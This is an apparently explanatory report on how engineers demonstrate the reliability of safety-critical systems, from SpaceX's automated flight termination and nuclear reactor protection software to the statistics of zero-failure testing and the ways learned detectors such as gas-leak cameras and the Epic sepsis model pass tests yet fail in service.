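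SpaceX first flew its automated destruct system in shadow operation, in which the computer made decisions but could not destroy the rocket, and a human officer kept control. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports only that there were "several" such flights. The system first became the primary means of destruction on 19 February 2017, on a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station. Medicine calls the same practice of shadow operation a silent trial.

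Several normal flights can provide useful evidence that the computer won't destroy a healthy rocket, because it should do nothing on each of them. They reveal very little about whether it would act when needed, since only a flight in which the rocket actually strays can test that. Shadow operation also leaves the final element untested, because the computer's command never reaches the explosive charges. Engineers have to cover both gaps with simulated flights and separate hardware tests.

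Flights with an older version of a system are also weaker evidence for the final one. Kevin Case, a range safety engineer quoted in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, said SpaceX had flown various versions to refine the design. That is a sensible way to develop a system, but if, for example, the programmers had changed how the computer checks a boundary after the eighth of ten flights, only two flights would have tested the new rule.

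Shadow flights were only part of the evidence. Vandenberg's safety office supported engineering test flights and risk-reduction flights before the 2017 launch. The unit described in Mobility Engineering took four years to develop instead of the expected one, and went through hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights. NASA-STD-8719.25 (NASA, 2018) sets out technical requirements for flight safety systems, but it is dated a year after the 2017 launch, so it was not the acceptance standard for the first operational use.

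The transfer of authority was also a larger step than the ones before it. The 45th Space Wing, the Air Force unit responsible for the launch, explained in *45th SW supports SpaceX's CRS-10 launch* that the new system removes flight-control staff and equipment from the control centre. A range could add an intermediate stage in which either the computer or the officer can destroy the rocket. A dangerous rocket would then go undestroyed only if both failed, although either could still destroy a healthy rocket by mistake.

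Defense Daily reports that the Federal Aviation Administration later approved automated systems for rockets from SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit, and that the Space Force set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for adopting them.

### The three approaches compared

| Stage | Hazard present | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor before fuel loading | No fuel in the reactor | Response times, logic and trip settings meet their limits | The owner's designated staff, plus any checks in the licence |
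| Reactor at low power | Chain reaction, normally under 5 per cent power | Low-power trips, alarms and control rods work | The owner's designated staff |
| Reactor at a hold point | About 25, 50 or 75 per cent power | Results meet their limits and match predictions | The owner's designated staff; the NRC inspects |
| LHC with a weak beam | Too little energy for serious damage | Monitors, interlocks and dump respond to real protons | CERN |
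| LHC with a stronger beam | More bunches, more protons or higher energy | Protection has worked at the previous step | CERN |
| Flight termination on a road or aircraft | No rocket | The computer applies its rules correctly to live data | The development team |
| Flight termination in shadow operation | A real rocket, with an officer in control | The computer's decisions are correct | The range and the launch company |
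| Flight termination in command | A real rocket, with the computer in control | Results of the ground tests, test flights and shadow flights | The range |

In each case, the organisation that wants to proceed has a large part in the decision, so setting the pass criteria before the test is even more important.

### When the hazard cannot be scaled down

Some equipment works only once. Certain new reactor designs, for example, use valves opened by an explosive charge, which can't be test-fired and then reused. The NRC recommends checking each valve's firing circuit with the charge removed, then firing a sample of the charges in a test rig. If the sample works, engineers have evidence about the batch, but the charge that goes into the reactor remains untested.

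The compressor station seems easier to start up in stages, because its owner can turn down the pressure. The crew could fill the pipework with nitrogen and test the valves, then introduce natural gas at 5 bar, and later raise it to 50. Gas escapes from a high-pressure pipe at a rate roughly proportional to the pressure, so a hole would release gas about a tenth as fast at 5 bar as at 50. An early accident would be less severe, and technicians would have a chance to find a badly fitted flange before the pipework reaches full pressure.

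Raising the pressure in steps is less useful for testing the leak detector. A smaller release looks different on an infrared camera, so the network might miss a leak at 5 bar that it would catch at 50. It might also recognise a slow cloud at low pressure but miss a fast, narrow jet at full pressure. Much of the difficulty comes from conditions unrelated to pressure, such as fog. A crew that raised the pressure in steps during a dry summer week could pass every hold point without testing the detector in fog.

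The owner could instead stage the handover by weather condition. At first, the detector might have sole responsibility for closing the valves only on clear days, while conventional gas sensors could also close them in rain, fog and snow. Each new condition would need its own evidence and hold point. The weather can change within minutes, though, so the station would need a reliable way to recognise fog and switch the sensors back in, and that switch would also need testing.

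The owner cannot create a harmless version of a large, full-pressure leak on site. Shadow operation avoids the need to create one, but with one real leak expected every ten years, a six-month trial has only about a 5 per cent chance of including any. Under the NRC's principle, the owner can still begin safely by leaving the conventional sensors connected to the valves while the detector is unproven. The principle doesn't specify when the sensors can be removed, and real leaks are too rare for the owner to wait for them before deciding.

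## How much reliability can testing prove?

Because real leaks at the compressor station are rare, engineers must create demands using controlled gas releases, recorded images or a simulator, and count how many the system handles. A few hundred successful tests can support a claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Supporting a PFD ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. The calculation also assumes conditions that real tests only partly meet.

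### The zero-failure rule

If a safety function has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of p, it handles n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a PFD of 0.01 therefore passes 100 tests in a row about 37 per cent of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that the PFD is below 0.01.

To find out how many tests are enough, the owner first chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a system whose PFD is as high as p. The test has to be long enough that

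(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so dividing by ln(1 − p) reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a PFD (p) of 0.01 and a 5 per cent risk (α), the number of tests required is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), which is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, rounded up to 299. Engineers call 1 − α the confidence level, here 95 per cent. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the number of tests required for 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the PFD.

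| PFD to demonstrate | Tests without a failure, 95 per cent confidence | Tests without a failure, 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, gives almost the same numbers in a guidance-only annex. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces them for 95 per cent confidence: about 300 demands for SIL 1, 3,000 for SIL 2, and so on up to 300,000 for SIL 4. These counts are for the strictest PFD in each band. Showing only the loosest SIL 1 value, a PFD of 0.1, would take 29 tests.

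Under the formula, the station's cameras and network must detect 998 leaks without a miss to demonstrate the PFD of about 0.003 left for them. At four controlled releases a day, this would take technicians about 250 working days.

### Good systems can fail the test

The zero-failure rule limits the chance of accepting a bad system, but it also often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A system with a true PFD of 0.005 is twice as good as the owner requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests. To have a 90 per cent chance, a system would need a PFD of about 0.00035, nearly 30 times better than the requirement.

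The owner can make the test fairer by allowing one or two failures and running more tests. Demonstrating a PFD of 0.01 or lower at 95 per cent confidence takes 473 tests if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. The table gives the chance of passing under each plan.

| True PFD | 299 tests, no failures | 473 tests, at most one | 628 tests, at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
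| 0.005 | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.002 | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

The planners have to choose a column before testing starts. Suppose they plan 299 tests with no failures, see one failure, and decide to continue to 473 tests. A system with a PFD of 0.01 can now pass in two ways, which raises its chance of acceptance from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

Allowing failures also makes more sense for one-off faults than for repeatable ones. If a valve is slow once in 473 tests and no one can find the cause, the owner might accept that as part of the permitted PFD. But few owners would leave a fault in place that makes the software miss every leak at one flange, even if the total number of failures was within the allowance.

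### What shadow operation can show

Shadow operation is a good way to measure false trips, because the detector should stay silent for nearly all of the trial. If false trips occur at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). The station's specification allows one a year, so the owner sets r to 1 and finds that e^(−t) falls to 0.05 after about three years.

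The trial must run without a false trip for three years at one station, or for about 110 days at ten stations that all run the same version. A trial from May to August would not test for false alarms in snow. A good detector can also fail by bad luck, since one that averages a false trip every two years would produce at least one in 78 per cent of such trials. If the plan allows one false trip, the trial needs about 4.7 site-years.

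Shadow operation provides almost no evidence about misses, because a station has only 0.1 leaks a year on average. If a leak occurred and the detector caught it, that single success would rule out only a PFD above 0.95, at 95 per cent confidence. Collecting 299 real leaks would take nearly 3,000 site-years, or about 30 years at 100 stations. The owner would also need conventional gas sensors or regular inspections to find the leaks that the detector missed, because the detector's records would not show them.

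The same arithmetic applies to the shadow flights of SpaceX's automated destruct system. If the "several" flights were five, and the computer never issued a destruct command for a healthy rocket, the result would still be compatible with a false-destruct probability of up to 45 per cent per flight.

Reliability is easier to measure in systems that face frequent demands. A monitor that faces five demands a day would face 299 within 60 days, but measuring its reliability would require finding out afterwards which ones it had missed.

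### The conditions behind the numbers

The formula treats each test as a random draw from the demands that the system will face in service. The operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how engineers built one for the protection software of a nuclear reactor. They listed types of accident, such as a broken pipe that loses coolant, and gave each type a probability. Within each type, they assigned probabilities to details such as the size and position of the break. A computer could then draw a type at random, followed by its details, and feed the resulting sensor readings to the software. For the station, engineers might draw the weather first and then the place and size of the leak.

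Even if every test is sound, the result can be misleading if the test profile, meaning the mix of conditions tested, doesn't match conditions in service. Suppose a detector misses one leak in 1,000 in clear air and one in 25 in fog. If 5 per cent of the tests involve fog, the detector's probability of failure on demand (PFD) in testing is about 0.003. If 20 per cent of real leaks happen in fog, its PFD in service is about 0.009, three times as high.

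The profile also includes the condition of the equipment when the demand arrives. Closing the isolation valves 299 times in a week without a failure would not show that they will close after standing open for six months. The valves' share of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore has to be estimated from failure rates and proof tests. Running many simulated demands mainly provides evidence about the logic and the detector.

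The tests also have to be independent. Suppose technicians film 20 gas releases and cut each film into 50 clips. If the detector recognises either all the clips of a release or none of them, the 1,000 clips amount to only 20 tests. Twenty successes support a PFD below about 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence, whereas 1,000 independent successes would support a PFD below about 0.003.

A person or program, which software testers call an oracle, has to judge correctly whether the system passed each test. The right answer is obvious when technicians create a leak themselves, but for a complicated reactor accident it may take a second program to work out when the shutdown should have started. If the oracle misses one failure in five, demonstrating a PFD of 0.01 takes 373 tests instead of 299.

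Finally, the system has to stay the same, so testing must start over with each software release unless the supplier can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results. All four conditions are harder to meet with a learned component, because nobody can list in advance what will make it fail.

### Can software have a failure probability at all?

It may seem odd to give software a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because software does not wear out as a valve does, and a program that fails in an exact set of circumstances will fail in them every time.

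The randomness is usually attributed to the demands on the program, since nobody knows when one will arrive that the program handles wrongly. If 0.1 per cent of the demands that occur in use trigger a fault, then one drawn at random from them causes a failure with probability 0.001.

Daniels and Tudor do not accept this for most software, mainly because a program can store data in one run that affects later runs. They give the example of a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, after which it returns to zero and the program produces a wrong output. A tester could see 65,535 correct runs, which by the zero-failure rule would support a failure probability below about 0.00005, even though the next run would be certain to fail. In another of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February runs without failure for 35,040 hours, from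 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

These examples are fair objections, but they apply to some tests more than others. The counter and the date are part of the conditions in which a demand arrives, so a good profile would include them. An engineer who knew about the counter could start some tests with it close to its limit. But the engineer might not know about it, and the only general remedy would be to let the system run for months before every test, which would make it impossible to run a large number of tests.

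Testing can prove more about a shutdown system than about most software. Littlewood and Wright argue that demands on a reactor's protection system are far apart in time, and that after a shutdown and restart the system may retain nothing from the previous demand. Even Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock whose logic stores nothing between runs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how simple the software is. The standards also disagree. IEC 61508 lists statistical testing as a recommended technique, while DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no credit for failure rates estimated this way. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Littlewood and Ladkin consider such evaluation increasingly important but found little practical guidance on how to do it.

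### After a failed test

When a test reveals a fault in shutdown software, the supplier will normally have to correct it, and a regulator must then decide how many tests the corrected version should pass. Littlewood and Wright show that requiring the original number again can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for earlier tests. An early failure is a sign of poor software, and starting again ignores that evidence. A supplier allowed to repeat the same test indefinitely would also pass it eventually, even without repairing anything.

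In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a range of beliefs about the probability of failure on demand (PFD), called the prior, and adjusts them in light of the test results. If the prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that the PFD is below 0.001, one fewer than the zero-failure rule gives. If the system fails once and is repaired, the total rises to 6,635, and the number of tests still to run after the repair depends on when the failure came.

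| First failure occurs on test | Further tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

In the last row, the supplier has to pass fewer tests after the failure than before it. Littlewood and Wright find this unsatisfactory and attribute it to the wording of the requirement. Being 99 per cent sure that the PFD is below 0.001 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, and the requirement doesn't limit how much higher.

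They prefer to calculate the chance that the system will handle all of the next m demands. With the same prior and n tests without a failure, this chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 such tests, it is 99 per cent for the next 46 demands. If one test fails, the total needed for the same prediction rises to 9,229, so a supplier whose software fails on the last of the 4,602 tests has to pass another 4,627. At the compressor station, 299 successful tests would give a chance of 300/310, or about 97 per cent, of stopping all of the next ten leaks, roughly the number expected in a century.

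Both rules rely on a model that assumes a repair never makes the PFD worse. The two authors acknowledge that this is a weakness, because a programmer who corrects one fault can introduce a much more serious one.

### Bringing in other evidence

The probability that a system is good after it passes at 95 per cent confidence depends partly on the share of bad systems among those tested, so it need not be 95 per cent. Suppose a buyer tests detectors that all have a PFD of either 0.001 (good) or just over 0.01 (bad). About 74 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones will pass all 299 tests. Of the detectors that pass, about 6 per cent are bad if half were bad to begin with, and about 38 per cent are bad if nine in ten were.

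Assessors usually know something about a system before the tests begin. They may have seen the supplier's earlier products, reviewed the design or audited the programming. Littlewood and Wright point out in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that people often combine such evidence with test results informally. Bayesian statistics is a stricter method, but the assessor has to supply a full prior, with a probability for every possible PFD, and hardly anyone holds beliefs that detailed.

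Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure, before any tests, that the detector's PFD is 0.001 or lower, and is willing to say nothing more. The least favourable case puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly 0.001 and the other 20 per cent just above 0.01, because a system that is only slightly too unreliable is the hardest kind of bad system to expose. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the PFD is no more than 0.01 is then at least

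0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 173 tests. An assessor who was only 50 per cent sure at the start would need 326, and one who was 20 per cent sure would need 479. The standard 299 tests are therefore too few when prior evidence is poor, but good prior evidence can reduce the number needed by more than a hundred.

The method allows for anything the assessor left unstated, but its result still depends on the stated figures being right. If the 80 per cent rests on weak evidence, such as a quick look at the supplier's brochure, then 173 tests are not enough. Two competent people could also disagree about whether the same design review justifies 80 per cent or 50, and the mathematics cannot settle that disagreement.

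### Where testing runs out

Some systems need to be far more reliable than a SIL 1 shutdown function. Designers of aircraft controls have often aimed for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to measure this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

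Butler and Finelli then looked at possible shortcuts, including reliability growth models, which use the record of past faults to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. In one experiment, the program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.08 per cent by the sixth recorded version. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure.

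Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the system, run them together, and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But different teams can make the same mistakes, so their versions may not fail independently. Testers would have to run the versions for as long as they would run a single system to show by experiment that joint failures are rare enough.

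Testing a shutdown system can still be practical despite these results. Butler and Finelli recognise an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and a simulator cannot run much faster. A reactor's protection system may face a demand less than once a year, but a simulator can present one every few minutes. At ten minutes each, 299 tests take about two days, 4,603 take about a month, and 46,050 take most of a year. At a PFD of about 0.00001, even a fast simulator would need many years or many copies, and small errors in the profile would matter more than the number of tests.

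Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 article, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and Strigini thought a team might build an ultra-dependable system but would not know it had succeeded until after very extensive use. They did not expect better mathematics to change this, and they judged that the good development practice the aviation industry relied on gave far less assurance than was needed.

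Daniels and Tudor reply that the industry's record since then has been excellent. They say nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that followed the aviation standard but failed to meet its requirements. They would rather developers prove mathematically that programs meet their requirements than count test runs. But their reply is itself an argument from past operation, and it supports the standard in general more than any new program. It also leaves out failures caused by bad requirements. Daniels and Tudor note that the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements.

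### Darlington

In the late 1980s, regulators had to decide whether software could be trusted to shut down a nuclear reactor. One of the first cases was the Darlington station in Ontario, Canada, where software alone decided when to shut down. The station had two separate shutdown systems, one with 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* describes the case from the point of view of an engineer on the verification team.

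In 1987 the Canadian regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, objected that the software worked but was not properly engineered. The company had finished the programs and tested them extensively, but many of the design documents did not exist, and there was no agreed definition of acceptable safety-critical software. According to Kelly, another underlying problem was that no one could put a figure on the software's reliability.

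The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who proposed an inspection based on tables. One team read the requirements and wrote down, for each output, what the software should do under every condition. Another team read the code and wrote down what it did, and a third compared the two sets of tables line by line. The teams did nearly all of this by hand. One routine with 34 executable lines produced about 21 pages, and the full set filled 24 thick binders.

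For example, a requirement for the compressor station might say that the valves close when the pressure is above 80 bar and stay open when it is below 80 bar. Written as a table, the requirement has no row for exactly 80 bar. An inspector who checks that the rows cover every case without overlapping will find the gap immediately, whereas a thousand tests at random pressures might never include exactly 80 bar.

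Darlington's owner reluctantly agreed to the inspection. Kelly estimates that it cost about 18 million dollars. Interest on the money borrowed to build the station was about 1.8 million dollars a day, so a ten-day delay would have cost as much. The regulator let the station operate, and it came into service in 1990, but the owner then had to rewrite the software under a prescribed process.

Kelly puts the final cost at over 30 million dollars and thinks the work did not increase safety. He objects that the inspectors focused heavily on the code and gave little attention to the compiler, the timing and the operating software underneath. This is one participant's opinion, and the regulator had wanted grounds for confidence as much as better code. But inspection is limited in the way he describes, because comparing the tables checks only the program as written, and problems in those other areas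 can still make it run incorrectly in the reactor.

Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, attribute much of the difficulty to timing, because any mathematical method is hard to apply to a program written without such a method in mind. When the software was rewritten in the 1990s, the engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verified about 70 per cent of more than 200 blocks of the design. The engineers checked the rest by careful argument. They also repeated the automated work by hand, because a fault in the prover could have hidden an error.

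Lawford and Wassyng warn against using proofs to reduce testing. A proof concerns a model of the system, while a test runs the real one.

### Wolsong and Sizewell B

Random testing was part of the plan at the Wolsong station in South Korea, which has reactors of the same Canadian type. Thai and McDonald's *Development of a Test Rig and its Application* describes the test rig that the Canadian developer, AECL, built for the station's trip computers. The rig generated random test cases, ran them automatically on the trip computers, and compared the responses with those of a test oracle. The engineers used it in the last stages of testing to validate the software and test its reliability. Automating the oracle made large numbers of tests practical, but it also meant that the engineers had to verify the oracle itself, and they used the rig for that too.

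A British utility volunteered to demonstrate statistically to the regulator that a reactor's software-based primary protection system had a probability of failure on demand of no more than 0.001. Littlewood and Wright developed their rules for failed tests from this case. They don't name the reactor, but the description fits Sizewell B in Suffolk, whose computerised protection system went through licensing in the same period. The plan called for 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 per cent confidence.

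The regulator based its licensing decision on qualitative arguments, with the statistical tests as additional evidence. The PFD requirement was also modest for a reactor, because the plant had a simple secondary protection system with no software.

In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge, Bloomfield et al., 1998), a study group that advised the British nuclear regulator concluded from this period that software can be shown to be only quite modestly reliable, and that safety cases should not require more. The group also doubted that complying with the standards of the time was enough on its own to show that a system was fit for use.

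### Two kinds of evidence in Britain

The British approach came to require two separate kinds of evidence. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for the British version of the EPR reactor, sets out how the companies planned to provide them. The supplier must show "production excellence" by following recognised standards, controlling quality and testing every function. People independent of the supplier then carry out confidence-building measures on the finished system, including their own analysis of the code and, for the most important software, statistical tests. If the assessors find a weakness in the supplier's work, the companies must compensate with further measures that differ from the independent checks, so that no activity counts twice.

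The report claims a PFD of 0.0001 for the main protection system, ten times stricter than the requirement in Littlewood and Wright's case. The companies proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release to support this claim at 99 per cent confidence. The zero-failure rule requires 46,050, so the plan had a small margin, but a single failure would raise the total needed for the same confidence to about 66,400.

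AREVA NP and EDF planned 500 statistical tests for a less critical automation system with a claimed probability of failure on demand of 0.01, which required at least 459. They estimated that a complete analysis of the system's software would take many tens of person-years and judged this out of proportion to the claim, so they reviewed the code less fully and relied on the tests to partly make up for it. They considered statistical testing impractical for the operators' terminal attached to the main protection system, because operators use the terminal continuously and its work does not divide into separate demands. The case for the terminal had to rest on reviews, code analysis and ordinary tests.

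## Why can a learned detector pass its tests and fail in service?

The conditions that make test results trustworthy are harder to meet with a learned component, and engineers cannot fully specify what it should do. So a detector with excellent test results can still miss leaks at the compressor station.

### No complete specification

One rule can close the valves when pressure exceeds 80 bar, but an infrared image has no single number to compare with a limit. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) compares the brightness of points near a leak with that of leak-free points. The two sets of readings overlap, so no threshold separates them, and the leak-free readings also drift over time.

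Engineers use neural networks in such cases because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a network can learn from examples when a full specification is impossible. The examples then serve as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the network responding sensibly to pictures that fall between its examples.

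This makes two common measures of how thorough testing is almost useless. Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. A typical image network applies the same multiplications and additions to every picture, so a single picture can bring code coverage close to 100 per cent, even if the network's answer is wrong. Requirement coverage is the share of written requirements with at least one test. The station's operating domain consists of day and night, each with clear weather, rain, fog or snow. Eight gas releases would cover all eight combinations, but one release in thin fog is little evidence of how the detector will perform in thick fog.

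Engineers can define some parts of an operating domain exactly. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes about 110,000 pictures, made with satellite imagery and flight simulators, for training and testing runway detectors. The aircraft is always between 280 and 6,000 metres from the runway threshold and within 3 degrees of the approach line. The weather is always good, partly because some of the image sources cannot simulate bad weather or night. A detector could therefore get every picture right without ever having been trained or tested on fog.

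### Ten thousand pictures, forty trials

Suppose technicians film 40 controlled gas releases for 25 seconds each. At ten frames a second they collect 10,000 pictures, but frames from the same release, like clips cut from one film, are not independent tests. Statisticians have a rough correction for grouped data like this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number from each release (250), and ρ measures how similar the results within a release are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table combines this formula with the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence.

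| ρ | Effective trials | Miss probability supported if the network misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | below 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 386 | below 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 80 | below 0.04 |
| 1 | 40 | below 0.07 |

The detector's share of the station's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.003, and these pictures cannot support that figure even if ρ is only 0.1. The assessor also cannot estimate ρ from a perfect result, because there are no misses to show how they group. A cautious assessor would count 40 trials, or fewer if all the releases took place in one dry week.

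Real test sets can be smaller still. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) describes a network that outlines methane clouds in satellite images. The network's test set contains 22 clouds in five scenes, and its scores depend strongly on which scenes the researchers set aside for testing. Finding all 22 clouds would support the claim that its miss probability is below about 0.13 if the clouds were independent, but only below about 0.45 if each scene counted as one trial.

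A test can also miss a shortcut the detector has learned if the test pictures come from the same place and days as the training pictures. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. At the station, every picture with gas might also show the technicians' white van. A network that had learned to recognise the van instead of the gas would pass a test on other pictures from those days, then miss a leak when no van was there.

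Bougacha and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by training on about half of their 260 airports and testing on the other half. The test set has tens of thousands of pictures but covers only about 130 airports. If the detector gets an airport's pictures either all right or all wrong, a perfect score supports an error probability below about 0.023.

### A site unlike the training data

Engineers use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in service. The National Academies list three causes:

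- The training data leave out part of the operating domain.
- The data come from a simulator that doesn't match reality closely enough.
- The mix of situations changes. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, so errors increase wherever the rare cases are common.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, measured the second cause by testing detectors of abnormal plant readings on a simulator and on data from a real plant. Blakely constructed the disturbances the same way in both settings, to imitate an attacker, and allowed the detectors a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the detection rate was 100 per cent on six of seven disturbances for classical methods and at least 89 per cent on two for neural networks. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell by different amounts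 for different detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks did worst.

The detectors that did better on the simulator also tended to do better on the plant. A simulator might therefore help an owner choose between detectors, but the detection rates measured on it shouldn't go into a PFD calculation.

Detectors may even rank differently in service than they did in testing. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detectors for drones and ground robots, found that the ranking changed when the images came from conditions unlike the training data, such as new locations and terrain. Using larger networks did not consistently solve the problem.

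Changes in appearance can also weaken detectors used in factory inspection. *SPARC* (2026) cites results for PatchCore, which looks for defects in pictures of industrial products. The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method scores a random defective item higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. PatchCore reached 99.1 per cent on one standard set of pictures but 71.0 per cent on another, where the background, lighting and viewpoint differ between training and use. The two sets also contain different products and defects, so distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. Comparisons within a single set still show a substantial loss when the viewpoint or lighting changes.

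### Small changes to a picture

A pressure trip that works at 81 bar should also work at 90, so a few tests near the limit cover a wide range. Engineers cannot reason this way about a neural network, because it may recognise a small leak and a large one but miss one in between.

A tiny change to a picture can reverse a detector's result. Suppose a simplified network multiplies each of n pixels by a positive or negative weight of typical size w, then adds up the results to get a score. If random noise changes every pixel by a small amount ε, most of the effects cancel and the score moves by about √n × ε × w. If someone instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight, nothing cancels and the score moves by n × ε × w. An infrared picture of 640 by 512 pixels has 327,680 pixels, so the deliberate change moves the score about 570 times as far as the noise, and testing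 with random noise would almost never find it.

Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. The National Academies report that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a benchmark of deliberately altered pictures. Mathematicians can prove that some networks give the same answer under limited kinds of change, but these proofs do not scale to large networks.

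A detector's performance on inputs designed to fool it is too pessimistic a guide to how well it will detect accidental leaks, because natural conditions such as the weather aren't designed to fool it. That performance matters more where sabotage is possible, since researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects.

### Wrong labels

Somebody has to label each test picture as showing gas or not. Random labeling mistakes usually make a good detector look worse than it is, which wastes money but is fairly safe. Mistakes shared by the training and test labels are more dangerous.

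Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real leaks, and the people labelling it overlook the 50 faintest. They also overlooked similar leaks in the training set, so the network has learned to ignore them. If the network catches 949 of the 950 labelled leaks and none of the 50 unlabelled ones, its measured miss rate is about 0.1 per cent, but its true miss rate is 5.1 per cent.

Even specialists find gas hard to label. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (Bue, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows two methane clouds that four experts outlined separately. They agreed that both were real but disagreed about their edges. Bright surfaces and instrument faults also create false clouds that experts can struggle to tell from real ones. The team excluded ambiguous clouds that needed other data to resolve. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a detector in service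 has to deal with ambiguous clouds too.

Controlled releases avoid much of the problem, but recordings of past operation do not, especially if the only labelled leaks are the ones staff noticed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had a case in which the labels depended on what staff noticed. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. The model updates the risk from the patient's medical records every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

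*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent, but in this test it was 63 per cent. The alert threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

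In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains why Epic's model was less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, but a hospital needs the most help with the patients its clinicians overlook. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, because Epic had used a different definition.

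The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation in which the AUC fell from 62 to 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it did better than the first version at every site. The table shows the threshold each health system would need to catch 60 per cent of cases.

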